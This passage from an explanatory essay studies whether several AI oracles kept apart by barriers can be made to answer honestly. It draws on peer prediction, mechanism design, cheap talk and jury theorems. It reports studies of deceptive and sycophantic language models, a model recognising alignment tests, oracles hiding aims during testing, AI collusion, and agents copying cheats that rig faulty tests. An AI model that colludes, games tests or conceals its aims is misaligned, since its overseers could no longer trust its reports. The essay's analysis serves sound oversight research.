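An oracle that randomises its reports, or gives the same report whatever its evidence, is processing its evidence before passing it on. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that such processing can never increase mutual information, whatever the other oracles do. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy if there are enough questions to measure the mutual information accurately. None of the other rules above makes honesty dominant. But dominance means only that A cannot do better by being dishonest. If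 B always reports "yes", A earns nothing whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

Suppose every oracle reports the opposite of the answer its evidence favours. Any two of them still agree on 66 per cent of bridges, and their reports on unrelated bridges still match 58 per cent of the time. They earn 0.08 per bridge, exactly as they would by being honest.

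Kong and Schoenebeck showed that a rule that doesn't use any knowledge of how the evidence is distributed cannot always reward the truth more than a joint relabelling of the answers.

A second set of bridges might have the two kinds of evidence reversed, so that "no" is as common as "yes" was in the first set. If the oracles swap their answers for either set, their reports look exactly like honest reports about the other set, so they must earn the same as those honest reports. Honesty therefore cannot pay strictly more than swapping for both sets, because honest reports about each set would then have to earn more than honest reports about the other. Swapping is also an equilibrium whenever honesty is an equilibrium for both sets, because each oracle faces the same choice of payments as an honest oracle in the other set.

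A rule that cannot check answers can at best reward honesty more than every other strategy except relabelling, such as everyone swapping "yes" and "no". Kong and Schoenebeck designed a rule that achieves this among equilibria in which all participants use the same strategy. It rewards individuals for agreeing but the group for disagreeing, so participants who collude to agree lower their total reward.

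They consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. An oracle that swaps its answers while the others are honest earns −0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Mytsyk and colleagues add that a trained model usually starts out mostly honest. To reach a full swap, it would have to pass through mixtures of honest and swapped answers, which earn less than full honesty or a full swap. A few questions with known answers would also reveal a swap that covered every question.

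### Experiments with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to written answers, which can be hundreds of words long and never match exactly. Instead of looking for matches, they used a separate language model, called the expert. The expert estimates how probable B's answer is, first without seeing A's answer and then after seeing it. A earns

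log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average of this score is the mutual information between the two answers. The full score sums these scores over every pair of participants and every expert. Qiu and colleagues proved that if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still close to an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts.

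The experiments used models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In one experiment, three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, answered 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas. The expert was a model with 7 billion parameters. The larger versions tended to score higher, although the scoring did not use the correct answers.

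In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

A more common method is to ask a second model to judge each answer directly. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better as a training reward than a judge with 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues also tried to use the scores from each method to tell honest participants from those instructed to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts less than a hundredth of the participants' size.

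Peer prediction generally worked better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out most of the answer alone, so seeing A's answer changes its prediction very little. A weak expert depends on A's answer, so its prediction improves a lot when A is honest and suffers more when A is deceptive.

The detailed results are less consistent. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. General knowledge may be the area where a widely held false belief is most useful for predicting what others will write.

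Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, but not participants who deceive together. This is the most important limitation for an agreement filter, because the filter shows a false answer only when every oracle gives it. They ran preliminary tests of collusion with four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

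In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's formula as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For each true-or-false question, the participants were 64 responses from a model with 3 billion parameters, each with an answer and a prediction. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23 per cent of questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it did so on 4 per cent, and its accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

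Repeating the training on four other models produced a significant reduction on the same questions in only one. That model eventually began giving the same response whether or not the user had stated an opinion, and choosing a version from before this happened required the true answers. Removing the reward for accurate predictions also made the original model collapse onto one answer.

It is unclear why the method works when it does. The robust Bayesian truth serum has a stronger guarantee for small groups but did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Another rule, which gives a larger reward for matching on rarer answers, worked about as well as Prelec's despite a weaker guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers makes the difference, but they ran each experiment only once. They also note that the reward pushes a model towards its own beliefs, so it would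 preserve any error the model believes.

### Checking a random sample

Oracles can also earn rewards by agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose every bridge has a file number, and all the oracles report "yes" if the number is odd and "no" if it is even. Their answers always match on the same bridge and half the time on unrelated bridges, so they earn 0.5 per bridge under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, more than six times what they would earn by answering honestly.

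Gao and colleagues proved that a rule cannot always prevent irrelevant information from earning the highest reward if it relies only on the participants' reports and doesn't use any knowledge of how the evidence is distributed. The reports alone don't show which kind of information they are based on, so whichever kind earns the most will be irrelevant in some situations. The problem is worse if useful evidence takes effort to find. Students who grade one another's essays, for example, can agree more easily about spelling than about the quality of an argument.

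The same rules can discourage truthful answers from a participant who knows more than the rest. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, and an expert may report Florida to match them. The paper's remedy assumes that experts can predict what less informed people will say. Participants give their own answer and can also predict the answers of people who know less, and the rule pays more for information that is harder to obtain. The questioners must know which kinds of information are harder to obtain, or learn this from a large number of questions.

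A simpler remedy is to check some answers. With probability p, the engineers check a bridge themselves and pay the oracle 1 if its report was right and 0 if it was wrong. Otherwise they pay it the same amount whatever it reported. An honest oracle judges 70 per cent of bridges correctly, and one that uses file numbers judges 50 per cent correctly. If examining a bridge costs an oracle 0.02, honesty is better when 0.7p − 0.02 is more than 0.5p, so the engineers must check more than 10 per cent of answers. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because the other oracles' reports no longer affect the payment.

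Gao and colleagues proved that using peer prediction for the unchecked answers increases the number of checks needed, for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that needs no knowledge of the evidence and works for any group of three or more. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments for unchecked bridges, an honest group earns 0.7p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.02 for each bridge, and a group using file numbers earns 0.5. The engineers would have to check about 71 per cent of bridges before honesty paid better. With the fixed payment, an oracle's incentives depend only on the checks, whereas peer prediction also rewards it for doing what the others do.

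The comparison assumes the aim is to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest rewards. If the oracles would settle on honesty anyway, peer prediction could keep them honest without anyone checking their answers.

Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme that extends a few checks to more participants by arranging them in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each lower layer earns rewards by comparison with the one above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer's rewards are large enough, but participants have to know which layer they are in.

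Random checks work only if the engineers can eventually find the truth for some of the questions, and if the oracles can't tell which answers the engineers will check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The engineers could wait until the oracles have answered before choosing which answers to check, so that the wording of a question gives no clue about whether it is a test. But an oracle may still know which answers nobody can verify, which is the weakness Bostrom saw in random checks.

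## What happens when the oracles want something other than the truth?

Rewards and random checks rely on the oracles wanting a high score. Suppose instead that A, B and C know whether the bridge is safe but care only about what the engineers do next. Perhaps all three want the bridge opened. The engineers can't check the answer, but they can choose the rule that turns reports into a decision, and they would like a rule that gets truthful reports whatever the oracles want.

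Economists call this the implementation problem. A planner who doesn't know the facts designs a rule for participants who do, and wants every equilibrium to lead to the outcome the planner would choose if they knew the facts. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) discusses a simple candidate rule for three or more participants. The planner asks everyone for the facts and, if all but one agree, ignores the one who disagrees.

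### Why a common lie is stable

Under this rule, the engineers follow an answer if at most one oracle disagrees. If the bridge is unsafe and all three oracles report "unsafe", none of them can change the result alone, so honesty is an equilibrium even if all three want the bridge opened. The agreement filter lacks this property, because an oracle that prefers silence to "unsafe" can block the warning by reporting "safe".

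The argument works equally well for a false answer. If all three report "safe" about a dangerous bridge, none of them can change the result alone. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the rule has many such untruthful equilibria. The honest equilibrium is also fragile when the oracles want the bridge opened. An oracle loses nothing by reporting "unsafe" if the other two do, but if there is any chance that they will split, it does better to report "safe".

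A common lie is harder to sustain under the agreement filter, because any one oracle can force silence by giving a different answer. The lie is an equilibrium only if every oracle likes it at least as much as silence. Three oracles that all want the bridge opened easily meet that condition.

Even strategy-proof rules can have bad equilibria, as Novikov (2026) points out in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*. If all five residents of the road report kilometre 0 under the median rule, the bus stop goes there and no resident can move it alone. They have little reason to all report kilometre 0, because honesty is never worse for any of them, but oracles that want the same false answer do have a reason to all report it.

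### The same preferences give the same game

Even a cleverer rule cannot always remove the bad equilibria if it uses only the oracles' reports. Whether a set of reports is an equilibrium depends only on the rule and on how the oracles rank the outcomes. If all three want the bridge opened whether or not it is safe, their rankings are the same in both cases, so every equilibrium for a safe bridge is also an equilibrium for an unsafe one. Adding oracles, asking more rounds of questions or requiring longer explanations does not change this, as long as an oracle can say the same things in either case. Maskin and Sjostrom state that a planner can therefore secure different outcomes in two cases only if some participant ranks some pair of outcomes differently in them.

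The oracles might still tell the truth, since honesty can be one of the equilibria. But the rule can't guarantee honesty, and a false answer of "safe" would be just as stable as a true one.

The economist Eric Maskin found a stricter requirement, which he called monotonicity, in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), a paper that had circulated since 1977. It resembles the property of the same name in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. An outcome that is right in one case must also be right in any second case where no oracle has moved another outcome above it in its ranking. If this requirement isn't met, no rule can make the equilibrium outcomes match the right ones.

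The proof starts with a set of reports that is an equilibrium in the first case and produces the outcome. No oracle prefers any of the other outcomes it could get by changing its own report. This is still true in the second case, so the same reports are still an equilibrium.

For the engineers, this means at least one oracle must rank "safe" lower relative to "unsafe" or silence when the bridge is unsafe than when it is safe. One oracle that wants the truth is enough, even if A and B always want the bridge opened.

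Maskin also proved a partial converse. With three or more participants, monotonicity is sufficient if the planner also accepts any outcome that all of them, or all but one, rank first. Economists call this second condition "no veto power".

The rule in his proof lets a lone dissenter change the result, but only to an outcome it would like no better if the others were right. Suppose A and B say the bridge is safe. C can get "unsafe" shown only if it would like that no better than "safe" when the bridge really was safe. An oracle that wants the truth meets this condition, but one that always wants bridges closed doesn't. The engineers must therefore know how C's preferences depend on the facts. The rule also needs an elaborate game, in which the oracles name numbers, to settle wider disagreements. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic.

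The no-veto condition fails if A and B always want the bridge opened, because two of the three oracles then rank "safe" first even when it is false. If the engineers know that any oracle with a bad motive favours "safe", they can treat the bridge as unsafe unless all three oracles report "safe". A single truthful oracle is then enough to keep an unsafe bridge closed. But under this rule, a single oracle that wants bridges closed even when they are safe could close every bridge.

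Maskin and Sjostrom also show that every monotonic rule is dictatorial if participants may have any strict rankings of three or more possible outcomes and exactly one outcome is right for each combination of rankings. In that setting, relying on equilibria instead of dominant reports doesn't avoid the problem in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The engineers need to know more about what the oracles want, or to get more from them than assertions alone.

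### Claims that oracles can prove

An oracle can claim that a cracked girder is sound, but it can't prove that claim. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what happens when interested parties can withhold information but not falsify it.

Suppose A wants the bridge opened, B wants it closed, and each can prove the condition of every girder with measurements that the engineers can check. If A shows only the sound girders, B has a reason to show the cracked one, and A then has a reason to show that the cracked girder carries no load. Whenever partial evidence would lead to the wrong decision, either A or B gains by completing it. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for background knowledge and strategic skill.

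Three oracles that all want the bridge opened will not correct one another. The engineers can respond by assuming the worst about anything the oracles don't prove. An oracle that wants the bridge opened would prove a girder sound if it could, so its failure to do so suggests that the girder is unsound. This can work even with a single oracle, but only if the engineers know which facts matter and the oracle can prove the good news when it is true. The second condition fails when the engineers need to know whether the bridge will survive eighty years of traffic, because no measurement available today can prove that it will.

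### Claims that nobody can prove

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that can be made without proof or penalty. Models of cheap talk usually assume that the decision an expert wants depends on the facts but is biased. For example, a bridge's true load limit might be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 tonnes, and oracle A always wants the posted limit to be 100 tonnes too high. The engineers can't correct for this by subtracting 100 from A's figure, because A would then add 200.

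In the standard model, A can credibly tell them only whether the limit is below or above 300 tonnes. They then post the average for that range, 150 or 650. If the true limit is exactly 300, A would like them to post 400, which is halfway between the two figures. Below 300 it prefers the lower figure and above 300 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie about which range is right.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether a second expert helps when both know the facts perfectly and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting two is never better than consulting one. If their biases are opposed, a second expert always helps, although the two still don't reveal everything unless the decision-maker allows rebuttals. Slight variants of one oracle may well share a bias, so consulting a second one might not help. The result doesn't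 carry over exactly to the agreement filter, because Bostrom's oracles answer without hearing one another.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a question covers several quantities rather than one, two experts can usually reveal everything in equilibrium, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision-maker's.

Suppose the engineers need load limits for the north and south spans of a bridge, and the true limits are 400 and 300 tonnes. Oracle A wants both limits posted 50 tonnes too high. Oracle B wants the north limit 50 tonnes too high and the south limit 50 tonnes too low. Each oracle's dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared distances between the posted limits and the ones it wants. The engineers ask A only for the difference between the limits, and B only for their total. Honest answers of 100 and 700 tonnes give the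 true limits of 400 and 300.

A would like to raise both limits, but its answer can only raise one and lower the other. If A reports a difference of 120, the engineers post 410 and 290, and A's dissatisfaction rises from 5,000 to 5,200. B would like to move the limits in opposite directions, but its answer moves them together, so it can't gain by lying either.

In an earlier version of the paper, Battaglini gave sufficient conditions for this to work: squared losses like these, simultaneous reports, and biases that don't lie along the same line. If B also wanted both limits too high, the engineers could trust either oracle about the difference between the limits, but neither about their total. The engineers also need to know the direction of each bias to divide the question correctly.

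The two oracles could still gain by lying together. The table shows their dissatisfaction if A overstates the difference by 50, B overstates the total by 50, or both lie in these ways.

| | B reports the true total | B overstates the total |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the true difference | A 5,000, B 5,000 | A 1,250, B 6,250 |
| A overstates the difference | A 6,250, B 1,250 | A 2,500, B 2,500 |

Each oracle is better off being honest whatever the other does, yet both prefer lying together to being honest together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. For the joint lie to succeed, each oracle must give up an immediate gain and rely on the other to do the same. A common lie under the agreement filter requires no such sacrifice, because an oracle that departs from it only makes the outcome worse for itself.

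### A slight preference for honesty

An oracle might also care a little about what it reports, not only about the result. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a participant partially honest if it prefers to tell the truth when lying would not get it a better outcome, but still lies for any gain. They proved that if there are three or more participants and at least one is partially honest, a planner needs only the no-veto condition, not monotonicity. The planner doesn't have to know which participant is partially honest.

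Their rule again ignores a single dissenter. A partially honest oracle that has joined a unanimous lie therefore prefers to switch to the truth, since switching doesn't change the outcome. This means that a unanimous lie is no longer an equilibrium. If there is more disagreement, the participant who names the highest number chooses the outcome, so anyone who dislikes a result can try to take control by naming a higher number.

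But the no-veto-power condition fails when all three oracles want a dangerous bridge opened, because it would require the engineers to accept "safe". Suppose C is partially honest, so it stops lying and reports "unsafe". The engineers ignore this single objection. A and B already have what they want, so they keep reporting "safe", and the result doesn't change.

If the engineers read C's objection and acted on it, C would know that telling the truth could keep the bridge closed, so it would lie instead. The agreement filter has the same drawback. When A and B report "safe", C's dissent would produce silence, which C likes less than the answer "safe", so its slight preference for honesty doesn't stop it from lying.

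The no-veto condition holds if no two of three oracles, or no nine of ten, have the same wrong outcome as their favourite. This condition is close to Bostrom's hope that deceptive oracles will want different lies, although Dutta and Sen's result depends on a different rule from his. An oracle that cared more about honesty than about the bridge would be far more useful, since under the agreement filter it could block the lie by itself.

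### Can separated oracles find the same lie?

Oracles that want the same thing still have to choose the same false answer. A yes-or-no question has only one, but when the possible answers are ten ranges of tonnage, oracles that can't communicate need some way to settle on the same false range.

Schelling studied this problem informally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and told them they would win only if an absent partner named the same one. Of the 42 people, 36 chose heads. When they could write any positive number, about two-fifths chose 1.

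A lie can stand out in the same way. Three oracles that want a high posted limit might all report the highest range on the list, or the one just above the truth. With two lies to choose from, they could fail to coordinate, but they would not necessarily return to the truth. An oracle that wants heavy traffic on a weak bridge may prefer no answer to the true one. Bostrom's argument therefore also assumes that the oracles prefer the true answer to no answer.

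Close copies have less need for a conspicuous answer to coordinate. If two oracles run the same program on the same information, without randomness, they give the same report, so each can predict the other's report from its own.

This might even let them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example of the two spans, suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability r, whichever choice A makes. Lying then gives A an average dissatisfaction of 2,500r + 6,250(1 − r), and honesty gives 5,000r + 1,250(1 − r). Lying gives the lower average when r is above two-thirds. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause B's. If A instead treats B's report as fixed, it will be honest even when B is an exact copy.

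Giving the oracles different code and information would lower r, but making them only "slightly different" might not lower it enough. Each oracle only needs to predict whether the others will lie and which lie they will choose, not every detail of their thinking.

### Would advanced AIs act together?

Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs would find a way to cooperate with one another. If twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he argues, it is arrogant to expect to trap them into betrayal. Each could consider the range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their aims could differ, as long as they all had something to gain. People couldn't join on equal terms because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate,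 but doubts that they could do enough to prevent a later disaster.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems and so can use them to work on AI safety. He also rejected the habit of picturing every such system as a mind pursuing its own goals. The conditions in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, such as diverse knowledge and adversarial roles, are meant to make collusion a losing strategy even for completely self-interested AIs.

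Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where a joint lie benefits every oracle, as in the example of the two spans. Better reasoning could raise r above two-thirds even though the barriers still hold. But a lie passes the agreement filter only if every oracle tells it. If each oracle independently had a one in ten chance of wanting the truth above all, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three did, and an 88 per cent chance that at least one of twenty did. Such an oracle wouldn't join in the lie just because it was clever, since it would have nothing to gain.

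That calculation assumes that the oracles' aims are independent, which may be false. If one training process produced all twenty oracles, it may have given them all the same unwanted aim, so the chance that at least one wants the truth may be little higher than for a single oracle. Neither Drexler's view nor Yudkowsky's has been proved. Drexler's proposal depends on the builders making the aims differ, but an oracle that wants the bridge opened may hide this during testing. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the builders can't assume the oracles will betray one another, but not that capable oracles will always collude.

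### What happens in experiments

Pricing experiments show that programs can collude without exchanging messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on GPT-4 also set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on how high the prices went.

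Sellers in these markets could see past prices and respond to them. Oracles that never see one another's reports, and that their operators reset after each question, can't punish a defector, which was how the sellers in the simulations kept prices high. But oracles that all prefer a lie to silence don't need punishment to keep them telling it, because the agreement filter gives no answer when they disagree.

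Language models have not always coordinated well. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) included a game in which both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. Two oracles that favour different lies would be in the same position. GPT-4 tended to stick to its own preferred option instead of taking turns, and did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move first. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

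Oracles that can see one another's work may not need to predict anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems that each contained a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

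When working alone, 7 per cent of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

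Approval made agents more likely to copy cheating, but it wasn't necessary. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

This was imitation, which didn't require the agents to share a goal or a plan. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, or may show an agent how to pass the test. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but they also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method mattered too. Oracles that can read one another's drafts could therefore all give the same bad answer because one of them gave it first. This is a reason to use Bostrom's barriers even when the oracles have no hidden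 aims.

Barriers would also block warnings, which worked well in these experiments. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest message about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In a separate comparison, 82 per cent of warned agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

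## How much evidence does agreement give when errors are related?

Oracles with no aims of their own can still agree on a false answer because they can make the same mistake. Suppose every oracle reports what it believes but is sometimes wrong. How much evidence their agreement gives then depends on how often each oracle is wrong and how often they are wrong together.

### Two oracles and a yes-or-no question

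Suppose oracles A and B are each right about 90 per cent of bridges, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 81 per cent of bridges and both are wrong about 1 per cent. They disagree about the other 18 per cent, so the engineers see answers for only 82 per cent of bridges. Of these answers, 81 out of 82, or 98.8 per cent, are right.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far the errors coincide beyond chance. If the oracles' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong is

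e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both error rates equal e, the formula becomes e² + ρe(1 − e). The probability that both are right rises by the same amount, to (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e). For two oracles that are each right 90 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Engineers see an answer | Shown answers that are right |
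|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

As the correlation between their errors rises, the oracles agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their answer is correct. At a correlation of 1, B makes the same errors as A, so consulting B adds no evidence. Engineers who chose the pair that agreed most often would therefore choose the pair in the table whose agreement is the weakest evidence.

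These figures are averages over both answers. If 95 per cent of bridges are safe and the errors are independent, oracles that agree a bridge is safe are right 99.9 per cent of the time, but those that agree it is unsafe are right only 81 per cent of the time.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula to study how often two language models accept the same false claim. It points out that a partner with less correlated errors may also be wrong more often, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose A is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If its partner is also wrong 10 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7 per cent of questions. If the partner is wrong 20 per cent of the time, both are wrong on 4.4 per cent, even with a correlation of only 0.2.

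A can also share all of B's errors when the correlation is well below 1. For example, if A is wrong about 10 per cent of bridges and B about 5 per cent, and A's errors include all of B's, A would never catch a mistake by B. The correlation would still be only 0.69, because A also makes errors that B doesn't.

### More than two possible answers

Independent errors are less likely to match when a question has more possible answers. The effect is clearest with poor oracles. Suppose two oracles are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently. On a yes-or-no question, both are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so an agreed answer is right 69 per cent of the time.

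If there are ten wrong answers and errors are spread evenly over them, two wrong oracles match only one time in ten. The probability that two oracles agree on a wrong answer then falls to 0.016, and an agreed answer is right 96 per cent of the time.

This gain depends on errors being spread across the wrong answers. If a share qⱼ of each oracle's errors falls on wrong answer j, two wrong oracles match with probability Σqⱼ². When half of all errors fall on one popular wrong answer and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, this probability is 0.28 instead of 0.1, and an agreed answer is right 89 per cent of the time. When all errors fall on the popular answer, the figure returns to 69 per cent, as if it were the only wrong answer possible.

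Errors often cluster like this because many of them come from a specific mistake that more than one oracle can make. For example, every oracle that leaves out the weight of the road surface will report the same wrong load limit.

A wrong answer can even be more popular than the right one, as when people are asked which American state is closest to Africa. Suppose 70 per cent of people say Florida and 20 per cent correctly say Maine. If two people chosen at random both name Florida or both name Maine, they are right only 7.5 per cent of the time. If three people all agree on one of these states, the figure falls to 2.3 per cent.

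### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for asking many people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group decides between two alternatives by majority vote, and two conditions hold:

- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.
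- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one-half.

The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

Because the agreement filter requires unanimity, it needs far fewer oracles to reach high confidence but often gives no answer. If the errors are independent and each oracle is right with probability p, each additional oracle that agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/(1 − p). For oracles that are right 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 with one oracle, 81 to 1 with two and 729 to 1 with three. When ten oracles that are each right 60 per cent of the time all agree, their answer is 98 per cent likely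 to be right, but they all agree on only 0.6 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

The independence condition is very hard to meet. The encyclopedia warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influences another. A secret ballot prevents such influence, as do Bostrom's barriers between oracles, but voters who never meet may still share evidence, concepts and methods. When one of these common causes misleads one voter, it is likely to mislead the others.

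Some versions of the theorem require only that votes be independent once we know the truth, such as whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this condition usually fails too. Jurors see only a shared body of evidence about the crime, and if that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all. Three oracles that read the same inspection report about a bridge are in the same position.

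Suppose the inspection report is misleading for 5 per cent of bridges. Each oracle judges 33 per cent of these bridges correctly and 93 per cent of the others, so its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. Given the report, the oracles' errors are independent. As the number of oracles grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right about the bridges with good reports and almost certainly wrong about the rest. Its overall accuracy therefore approaches 95 per cent, whereas Condorcet's theorem would predict 100 per cent.

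Unanimity is more reliable than a majority here. A misleading report convinces two-thirds of the oracles on average, but rarely all ten. All ten agree on only 46 per cent of bridges, but when they do, they are right 99.8 per cent of the time. Unanimity loses this advantage when a common cause misleads every oracle.

### A common cause that misleads everyone

Suppose that for 2 per cent of bridges, something such as the faulty handbook makes all the oracles give the same wrong answer. For the other 98 per cent, each oracle is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. If c is the probability of the common cause and a is the accuracy without it, the probability that a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right is

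(1 − c)aⁿ / [(1 − c)aⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − a)ⁿ + c].

| Number of oracles | How often they all agree | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 74% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 36% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 85.6% |

Adding a third oracle to the first two makes a unanimous answer more reliable, because the third catches most of the remaining independent errors. Each oracle after that makes a unanimous answer less reliable. Twenty oracles that are each right 90 per cent of the time will rarely all be right at once, but the faulty handbook always makes them unanimous, so a larger share of unanimous answers comes from the handbook as oracles are added. With 37 or more, a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

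*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in several settings. In one, a Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of pots contain an additive that makes the test give a "British" result 90 per cent of the time, wherever the pot came from. Confidence that the pot is British rises to about 95 per cent after five positive results. Further positive results lower it, because a long run of them from such an unreliable test suggests that the pot contains the additive.

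Gunn and colleagues also considered police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses and assuming that half of all suspects are guilty. If 1 per cent of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick out the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the suspect's guilt 95 per cent certain. Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all of them found him guilty.

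In these examples, the hidden fault makes the evidence worthless, so confidence falls towards 50 per cent. The faulty handbook always produces a wrong answer, so confidence falls towards zero instead.

The calculation suggests that, with twenty oracles, the filter should favour answers with one or two dissents over unanimous ones. If the common cause always misleads all twenty oracles, a single dissent proves that it is absent. An answer that nineteen support is then almost certainly right, whereas a unanimous answer is right only 86 per cent of the time. Yet the filter shows only the unanimous answer. The difference is smaller if some oracles can escape the common cause. If it misleads each oracle independently with probability 0.95, an answer is right 94 per cent of the time when all twenty support it, 97 per cent when nineteen do and 99 per cent when eighteen do. With only two or three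 oracles, there is no reason to prefer a split.

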